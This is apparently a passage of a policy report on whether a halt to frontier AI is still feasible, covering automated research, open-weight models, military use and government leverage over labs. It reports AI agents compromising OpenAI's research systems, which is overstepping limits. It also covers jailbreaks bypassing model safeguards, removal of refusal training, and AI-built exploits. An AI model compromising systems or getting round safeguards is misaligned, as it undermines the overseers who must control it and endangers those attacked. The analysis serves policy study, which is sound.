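It is also hard to tell when a company has crossed the line. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the document, where it said it had plausibly passed 2. METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from figures in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe,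 but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that measurement is not getting any easier.

The threshold that would most affect a halt is AI research that needs no people. Staff could then no longer stop a project by refusing to work on it, and AI systems could build better successors as fast as the chips allow. No company had reached this point by December 2026. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028. According to Axios, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

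This threshold has a clear mechanism but may give little warning. A company's staff could go from occasionally correcting the automated research to not correcting it at all within a few months, and outsiders would see only that the company's models were improving faster.

### AI researchers have an off switch

Fully automating AI research would weaken the checks on it that depend on people but strengthen those that depend on hardware. An AI researcher can do nothing without chips, whereas a human can work out a better algorithm on paper, where no inspector would notice. So the more of the research AI does, the more of it a government can stop by cutting the power to data centers.

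The hardware is also concentrated. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel that about a third of the computing power coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic. For now, a few governments could shut down most of the world's automated AI research by closing a modest number of sites.

OpenAI has shown that at least a brief stop is practical. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. It resumed some of the other work under tighter controls and left the rest paused.

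A narrower order could fail because computing power can shift to other models. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of early signs that it might be dangerously good at hacking. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. A government ban on research into one kind of model would probably have the same effect, so the government would have to decide what the freed chips could be used for, or turn them off.

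Switching off the data centers also cannot undo what AI has already discovered. If automated research had made training 1,000 times more efficient before governments acted, a training run that once required 10^27 FLOP would require only 10^24, which 16 H100s can complete in two years. Closing the large data centers would stop further research in them, but someone with a small hidden cluster and the new methods could still train the model. The speed of automated research therefore matters even if governments can shut it down, because each gain made before a halt makes the halt harder to enforce.

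Someone also has to know when to use the switch. OpenAI's staff could see what its agents had done in July and shut the service down themselves. A government would have to rely on what the company told it, or on inspectors with better access than METR had at Anthropic.

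## What can a halt still stop once powerful models can be downloaded?

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it, whatever governments later decide. A halt could still stop developers from building better models, because that takes far more hardware than running an existing one. The release of open-weight models therefore doesn't show that a halt is already pointless, as some people conclude.

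Governments could still prevent most new training and stop companies from publishing stronger models. But once a model has been released for download, they permanently lose the ability to keep people from getting it.

### Why nobody can take back a release

A model's weights are a large computer file that costs little to copy. Every copy works as well as the original, and nobody keeps track of who has one. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, fix weak safeguards or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says developers permanently lose these options once they release the weights.

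Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can remove this safeguard with further training, which takes far less computing than the original training. Attackers may not need to retrain the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an open model that Z.ai announced in August. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two earlier Chinese models.

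A release does not give away everything needed to build a successor. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Someone who downloads a model also does not get the developer's data center or staff, but they do get a head start, because they can train the model further or use its answers to train another one.

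### How close open models are to the frontier

Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Its estimate in October 2025 was three months. Mozilla estimated the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

Open models are further behind in hacking. In July, AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It warned that open models might not repeat the large jump that closed models made in April. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index.

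The strongest open models are Chinese, but companies elsewhere release large ones too. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27 and of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. The French company Mistral released its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, and Amazon released Ergo on December 1.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates each model's lag on the day its weights came out: 95 days for Kimi K3, 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 days for Ergo. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days.

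### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At 4 bits each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes and fit in the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each. The released version is slightly larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's official description, gives the format as MXFP4, which uses 4 bits per number plus an 8-bit scale for each block of 32. That averages 4.25 bits per weight, and developers usually store some parts of a model at higher precision.

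The cloud company Hyperstack measured the downloaded files at 1,561 gigabytes, so the weights alone need 12 H200s. These chips usually come in servers of eight. *Kimi K3* (2026), a recipe from the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, uses two servers. With Nvidia's newer B300 chips, the model barely fits in one server, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026).

Only 104 billion of the parameters are active for any one token, but the chips still have to hold all the parameters because the next token may need a different set.

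Users can reduce the hardware they need by compressing a model or choosing a smaller one. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* compresses most of the weights to 2.5 bits and runs on eight H200s, though a model compressed this much usually loses some accuracy. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model with 375 billion parameters, which would fit on two H200s at 4 bits per parameter. Its developers rank it first or second among open models on most coding and agent tests, but it is weaker at expert-level science.

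An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100 but has more memory. The MIRI draft treaty covers only clusters more powerful than 16 H100s, so someone could run Kimi K3 on 16 H200s without registering them, unless governments also capped the memory of unmonitored clusters.

| Use of Kimi K3 | Hardware needed | Chance of finding a hidden site |
|---|---|---|
| One user | 8–16 H200s | Low |
| A company running about 1,200 agents | 64 chips | Low |
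| A fleet of 100,000 agents | About 5,200 chips, drawing 7 megawatts | Uncertain, but better |

The last column follows Scher and colleagues, who thought intelligence services would struggle to find fewer than 100 chips but could probably find 10,000. The company's 64 chips are the minimum Moonshot AI recommends.

The agent numbers are rough estimates that assume each agent generates 50 tokens a second. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 208 billion operations. An H100 working at a fifth of its peak speed would therefore generate about 960 tokens a second. Agents also read a lot of text, so a real fleet would need more chips.

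For a single user, a hosting service is usually cheaper than a private cluster. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on rented chips for $64 an hour. The fastest setup that vLLM tested generated 370 tokens a second for one user, or 1.3 million an hour. At Moonshot AI's price of $15 per million tokens, an hour of that output would cost about $20. People who don't need secrecy therefore have a good reason to use a company that governments can regulate.

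### What a halt could still reach

| Activity | How enforceable a ban would be | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training successors | Good for large projects | About 1,000 hidden chips may be enough to train a weaker model |
| Large-scale fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) | Moderate | Smaller changes need little more hardware than running the model |
| Large-scale inference | Moderate | Users can split the work between small sites |
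| Hosting services | Good | Private clusters would keep running |
| Making new chips | Very good | Existing chips last for years |
| Publishing stronger models | Good in countries that take part | A single leak or an outside country could defeat it |

Publishing a model's weights makes little difference to a ban on training its successors from scratch. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, and Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 4×10^24 and 6×10^24 FLOP to train. Both are well over the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24. Sixteen H100s would take more than eight years to complete the smaller run. But 1,000 H100s could complete the larger one in about ten weeks, and a site of that size might escape detection. The ban would therefore depend on tracking chips, just as it would if every model were closed.

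Hosting services are much easier to find because they advertise for customers. NVIDIA (2026) offers Kimi K3 on its website. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hosting company Fireworks processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March. Governments could require these companies to block particular uses, such as automated AI research.

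Limits on large-scale inference would do little to stop a single attack. In AISI's simulated break-in to a company network, an attempt cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but at that price a user can afford many attempts.

It is easiest to act before a developer publishes the weights. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and published its weights 11 days later. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the interval was 12 days. Between launch and publication, people could already use each model, but Moonshot could still withdraw it. A government could lengthen this interval and require safety tests before publication.

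Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* adds that the White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly does not cover open models. A US rule would not apply to the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai, so China would need a similar one.

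### How much could someone improve a downloaded model?

GLM-5.3 shows how much a developer can improve a model without training a new one from scratch. It came out two months after GLM-5.2 and uses the same base model. Z.ai said that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, but Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, like Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview. A halt that banned only training from scratch would have allowed this improvement.

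A small group would have much less hardware than Z.ai, a large developer. The MIRI draft would cap further training of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP, which sixteen H100s would take 73 days to reach. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so 10^23 FLOP would train Kimi K3 on 160 billion tokens. That is a lot of data for post-training, so the cap would not be very strict in this case.

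Memory is a bigger obstacle. A common method for training every parameter stores about 16 bytes per parameter, including the corrections it is applying. For Kimi K3, that comes to 45 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about 320 H200 chips. Developers can save memory by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on, which needs little more hardware than running the model. This often works well for teaching a narrow skill, but is less likely to make a model generally more capable.

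Outsiders began working on Kimi K3 immediately. On the day Moonshot published the weights, LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced software for training the model further. The company Inferact released a small helper model that predicts the next few tokens for Kimi K3 to check. In vLLM's tests, the helper raised Kimi K3's speed from 118 to 370 tokens a second.

A small group can therefore make a downloaded model faster, cheaper and probably better at particular tasks, which could include dangerous ones. But nobody has shown that a few dozen chips can turn such a model into a new frontier model.

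### The rising floor

The best model that anyone can download sets the minimum capability available to everyone. New releases can raise that minimum, but it falls only if every copy of the model disappears. The table shows how it rose on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI revises its scores as it adds tests, so differences of a point or so mean little.

| Weights released | Open model | Score |
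|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, updated version | 142 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B | 146 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 148 |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 152 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 157 |

If governments had halted training and releases at the end of July 2025, the floor would have stayed at about 146. If they had done so a year later, it would have stayed at 157, well above GPT-5, the best American model of August 2025. Either halt would have stopped further progress, but the later one would have left everyone with permanent access to much more capable models.

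Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April so that trusted organizations could repair their software first. Those organizations found more than 10,000 flaws. Five months later, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar abilities had become available to attackers. Bogaart and colleagues report that, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backward from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Defenders can use the same model to find flaws, but they have to install the repairs before attackers strike.

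A halt on training alone would not stop the best downloadable models from becoming more capable. If companies could still publish models they had already trained, one release could bring downloadable models up to the frontier. On the index Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 368, and companies may have stronger models that they haven't released. A halt would therefore need to restrict publication and require developers to protect their weights from theft, since a stolen model that spreads online is as hard to recall as a published one.

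How much a higher floor matters depends on the danger a halt is meant to prevent. If the danger is superintelligence, a halt can still succeed even though Kimi K3 is available, because that model is far from superintelligent. If the danger is criminal misuse of AI, it may already be too late for a halt to prevent some of the harm. If a developer published a model that could cause a catastrophe by itself, a later halt could no longer prevent that danger.

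### The case for open release

Open models have benefits that closed ones can't fully match. AISI notes that users can run them without sending data to the developer, adapt them to particular tasks, and rely on them without worrying that a company will change or withdraw them. Researchers can examine the weights directly, which some safety research requires. That access could also help with a halt, since governments need to know what existing models can do before they set a limit.

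Open release also spreads power more widely. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on phones without a signal. Many such uses need only small models, so a ban on publishing stronger frontier models would not affect them.

If none of the largest models were open, a halt could leave a few companies in control of the best AI for years, protected from new competitors. Open models would limit that power and give users an alternative if a company raised its prices or shut down, which could make a halt on training easier to accept.

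Competition from open models could slow development or speed it up. Cloutier and colleagues describe the fear that cheap open models will destroy the frontier labs' profits. Lower profits would leave the labs less to spend on training, but might also push them to release better models sooner.

Supporters also argue that open models help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach involving OpenAI. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a defense built against one attack will also work against a vast number of others. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change tactics in a week.

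Both arguments have merit, but a mistaken delay is easier to correct than a mistaken release. If a government delays a model that turns out to be safe, the developer can release it later, and users will have lost some months of benefit.

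## Does military reliance on AI rule out a halt?

Some people argue that once armed forces depend on frontier models, stopping development would look like disarmament, which no great power would accept while it distrusts its rivals. Generals may see a delay of a few months in getting a better model as a threat, while most other customers can wait.

The United States has already used a frontier model to help choose targets in a war. But the Pentagon replaced that model's supplier in about seven months, and a halt to training would leave existing military systems running. Secrecy is the more serious problem, because each side would fear that the other was training better models at a military site.

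The argument has four steps, and each needs its own evidence:

- **Use:** Armed forces use frontier models in real operations.
- **Dependence:** They would fight much worse without these models and could not quickly go back to older methods.
- **Need for better models:** Today's models are not enough, even if no rival gets better ones.
- **Refusal:** Governments would reject a limit on military AI even if it also bound their rivals.

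### Maven and the war on Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage with AI. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the resulting platform, which collects data from drones, satellites, radar and other sources (179 of them at one US command in 2024) and shows the results on one map. Image-recognition models draw a box around each possible target. The user picks a target, compares the aircraft or weapons that could reach it, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program.

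Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. CSIS says that is ten times what was possible before Maven. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to a White House count reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

There is strong evidence that the military uses Anthropic's Claude. Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reports that in Iran the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Commanders could request lists of particular kinds of target, such as missile batteries. After a strike, the system could process damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Amodei wrote in February that the military and intelligence agencies also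 used Claude for planning and cyber operations.

It is less clear how much of Maven's speed came from Claude. An unnamed US official quoted by CSIS credits image recognition with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. Image-recognition models usually take far less compute to train than frontier models, so a halt on frontier training could still let the Pentagon improve image recognition, which brought the larger gain.

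The best evidence of dependence comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. An army that no longer trains that many targeting staff could not replace them quickly if it lost Maven.

### How large are the military programs?

CSIS estimates that Maven had about 80,000 users by the spring of 2026, four times as many as a year earlier. In March the Pentagon made it a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The Pentagon's request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system for managing battles.

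The military also has a general chatbot portal, GenAI.mil, which had almost 1.7 million users in July, according to Nextgov. The portal already offered Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Having many users does not necessarily mean that the military depends heavily on the portal. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who said that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, where the portal did not yet let staff build agents.

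These sums are small by the standards of frontier AI. Anthropic spent more than four times the 2027 Maven request on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's Pentagon contract of July 2025 was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about 1% of its revenue in that quarter of 2026. Google, OpenAI and xAI won contracts at the same time (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The Pentagon is thus one customer among many for models that companies develop mainly for civilians. It could afford to spend much more, since its yearly budget is around $1 trillion, but so far it has not had to pay for frontier training itself.

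China's armed forces have had "intelligentized" warfare as an official goal since at least 2019, but the government does not publish what they spend on AI, so outsiders can't tell whether the Chinese military relies on frontier models as much as the American military does. That uncertainty alone gives American officials a reason to assume that it does.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, US missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and most of the dead were children.

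The causes are disputed. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by US Central Command found that intelligence maps still showed the site as part of a military base, and that the school was put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. In March, officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry who blamed old intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays these findings, but its headline overstates them. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision.

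The Pentagon began its inquiry in March. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the inquiry's findings the same month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not published them in late October.

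If Bloomberg's account is right, Minab is evidence that the military depends on such software, because the Pentagon had cut staff while relying on it for work that used to take human analysts hours. But it is poor evidence that the military needs better models. A more capable model might have recognized the school, but only with current images, which would also have helped a person or an older model.

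### What happened when the Pentagon dropped Claude

The day before the war began, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Claude, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on its use. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in the fall of 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

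The later court dates below come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree. He threatens to blacklist the company or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. |
| February 27 | Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gives the Pentagon six months. Hegseth bars military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. |
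| February 28 | The United States attacks Iran with Claude still in Maven. |
| March 3–5 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon tells its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. |
| March 26 | A federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocks the measures before her. |
| April 8 | An appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend a parallel designation under another law. |
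| August 27 | Lin rules that the measures before her were illegal. |
| September 25 | The appeals court upholds the parallel designation by two votes to one. |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case, which is still pending in November. |

In March, many people expected Claude to be hard to replace. *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (The News, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the Pentagon could struggle to give it up. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had relied on a single AI vendor and could not easily start using others, because fitting a model into classified systems takes a lot of work.

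By September 10, about 90% of the work had moved to other companies' models, according to Michael, who said Maven had moved "months ago". BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was built into several systems, according to the Korean news site inews24. The change took a little over seven months, partly during a war.

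Michael also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He had led the dispute with Anthropic, so he had a strong incentive to call the change a success, but there is no public evidence that the change seriously hurt military operations.

This shows that the Pentagon did not depend heavily on one supplier, but not that it could manage without frontier models, because it replaced one such model with others. A harder test would be to run Maven for some months with no language model, and there is no public record of anyone doing so.

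The courts disagreed about the blacklisting, but neither ruling forced the Pentagon to keep Claude. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its own vendors. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the appeals court's majority accepted that the Pentagon had reason to fear models "shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. The decision let the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defense work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

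In the dispute, Hegseth objected to limits set by a private company and demanded access for every *lawful* purpose. A halt ordered by Congress or by treaty would change what is lawful, so the dispute doesn't prove that the military will accept no limits on AI, as is sometimes claimed. The Pentagon might fight such a law fiercely, and we can't tell from this dispute whether it would win. Governments have also accepted at least one mild limit, in the November agreement between Trump and Xi on human involvement in military decisions.

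### A halt on training leaves military systems running

Lin's ruling also explains why the military can use a model in war without needing a new one. A model installed on the Pentagon's systems does not change or wear out on its own. Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what the military typed into it. To update Claude, the company had to train a new model and replace the old one.

If governments halted training tomorrow, the models already on classified networks would work as well as before. Palantir could still connect new sensors to Maven and improve the software around the models. The United States and China would both keep what they had, so a halt would preserve the American advantage instead of removing it. China might object for that reason.

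Disarmament is a poor comparison, then, unless armed forces need better models for their own sake. There is clearly some demand for newer models. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that federal agencies were pressing for Anthropic's Mythos in June despite the dispute. Lin's ruling cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it in April, less than two months after Trump's order.

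Much of this demand comes from competition. Michael said the Pentagon wanted several suppliers because the leader changes every month and a single supplier might not keep up. If nobody could train a better model, no supplier would fall behind. The same applies to hacking, where Mythos was far ahead of older models and an agency wants the best model partly because an opponent may soon have one as good.

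Military demand for fully autonomous weapons is a stronger objection to a halt. Anthropic refused to allow this use partly because it considered today's AI too unreliable. A military that wants such weapons and agrees with that assessment has a reason to want better models whatever its rivals do, and a halt would deny it a future capability. Governments have given up future weapons before, but usually when they trusted the other side to do the same or could check that it did.

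### The fear of a secret program

A general who accepts all of this can still object that a military can safely stay with its current AI models only if its rival does too. If one country secretly trained a much better model, the other might not find out until its networks failed or its forces lost a battle.

A site that legitimately runs military models could also train a new one. Running 100,000 military agents on Kimi K3 would take roughly 5,200 chips. With fast enough connections, those chips could instead complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about eight months. Satellite images of the building would not show whether the chips were running models or training one.

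Inspectors would have to look inside military AI facilities, where officers might be choosing targets or planning cyberattacks. Few governments would welcome a rival's experts there. Countries have made arms control treaties both with and without inspections. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and then ran a huge secret weapons program. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia each allowed up to 18 inspections a year at bases and other nuclear weapons sites, until the inspections lapsed.

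New START's inspectors could count missiles without learning how to build them. Inspectors might similarly be able to count the AI chips at a military site, and check that the connections between them are too slow for large training runs, without seeing what the chips process. But visits to known bases could not rule out a hidden site.

These measures would reduce the risk of cheating but not remove it. Whether a country would accept the remaining risk depends on how much its rival could gain from a secret lead. It might tolerate some risk that the rival gains a slightly better targeting tool, but almost none that the rival builds a superintelligence, which is the same danger that makes a halt attractive.

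### What would count as passing this marker?

Heavy use of AI in war does not rule out a halt, since the United States already uses it heavily and could still stop training frontier models. Two other events would be much stronger evidence that it is too late to halt.

A law or treaty could halt frontier AI training but formally exempt military training runs. Nuclear inspections already have a similar gap, because countries without nuclear weapons may withdraw uranium from inspection to fuel submarines. An exemption for military AI would defeat most of the purpose of a halt, since a model trained for the military could be just as dangerous as a commercial one. Other countries would probably demand the same exemption. But outsiders could read the exemption, and governments could repeal it.

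The other would be classified frontier development, in which a government trained models more capable than any public ones at its own secret sites. Even if companies then stopped, the most capable models could keep improving. No such program is publicly known in either country, and as of late 2026 the Pentagon was still buying its frontier models from companies.

A government would have good reason to hide a program like that, so outsiders would have to watch for indirect signs. These might include defense agencies buying tens of thousands of advanced chips, far more than their existing models need, or leading researchers leaving companies for secret work.

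## Can governments still make AI companies stop?

A halt works only if companies obey it. Some people think AI companies have become so rich, and so useful to governments, that no government would order a halt or could enforce one. One version of this claim is Alfour's "soft point of no return", where captive institutions have lost any independent will to govern.

Events in 2026 contradict the claim that governments have already lost all power to stop AI companies. In June the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two best models within hours, and two weeks later OpenAI let officials decide who could use its newest model. But both interventions concerned the release of models. American officials have not tried to stop a frontier company from training them, and they would probably need a new law to do so.

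### What capture would mean

People use "capture" for two nearly opposite accusations. One is that companies use money and influence to prevent regulation. The other, usually called regulatory capture, is that they encourage regulation because it will hurt smaller competitors more than it hurts them. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, has accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

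Only the first kind would make a halt impossible. A company that asks the government to license AI models has accepted that the government could refuse it a license.

When a government declines to halt AI, it is hard to tell whether companies have captured it or it disagrees that a halt is needed. The Trump administration does not want to halt AI, partly because it fears losing to China. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher, warns in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. That could happen without any pressure from companies. The best evidence about capture therefore comes from cases where officials wanted something a company did not want to give.

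### How Anthropic lost its two best models

In an executive order signed on June 2, 2026, Trump told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for companies to let the government examine powerful models up to 30 days before release. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of organizations that defend computer systems. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against hacking.

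Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to it, then found a way around some of those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their technique got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using either model, whether they lived abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone that night, three days after Fable 5 became available.

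*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of what led to the letter. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and that other public models had it too. It later reported that every model it tested, including small and old ones, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it also reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing center, considered the company's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

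Anthropic objected publicly but obeyed. Over the next two weeks it trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 the Commerce Department let a list of trusted organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, quick warnings about serious failures of its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research.

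OpenAI complied with the government's request without an order. *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to about 20 companies that the government had approved. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not to need approval for each customer. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary and said the process should not become the "long-term default". The general release followed in July. Seeing what had just happened to Anthropic must have made the request harder for OpenAI to refuse.

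### The law behind the letter

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter. In such a letter, the department's export office privately tells one company that it now needs a license to export a particular item. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The Export Administration Regulations, which are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorize these letters. Officials had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein notes that they had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

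The export rules fit this use poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners of every nationality. The letter also relied on the concept of a "deemed export", where releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's country. But people who use Fable 5 receive answers to their questions and never see the weights or the code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service that these rules do not cover.

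The department could reply that foreigners can copy a model's abilities through distillation. According to the article, that reply would probably fail, because the rules also exempt compiled software, even though a skilled person can partly turn it back into source code. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face, but notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. Representatives evidently thought existing law might not be enough.

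One company sued over the order on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later. The order worked even though its legal basis was unsettled, and it worked quickly partly because Anthropic complied first and argued afterward. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic instead went to court and won a temporary block on some of the measures within a month. A company that fought an export order the same way might delay it or get it overturned.

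### Stopping a release is easier than stopping training

Anyone with an account can check whether a company has withdrawn a model, but confirming that it has stopped training the next one would take inspectors inside its data centers, using tools that are mostly unfinished.

The June letter also targeted foreigners. It did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using the withdrawn models internally or training better ones, and in November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which is considerably more capable. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) observes that regulators increasingly ask who may use a model rather than whether it should exist. A halt would require them to consider again whether a model should exist.

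Export law could still disrupt training. Rozenshtein thinks it applies most clearly to a model's weights, and controls on those would deny access to employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. This would badly disrupt labs with many foreign researchers, though their other employees could keep working.

Blocking releases for a long time might reduce training indirectly, because companies could not earn money from new models. Anthropic warned that the standard behind the June order, if applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But a lab that does much of its research with AI has a reason to train models it never sells, because each one could help it build the next. It could keep doing this as long as it had money from older products.

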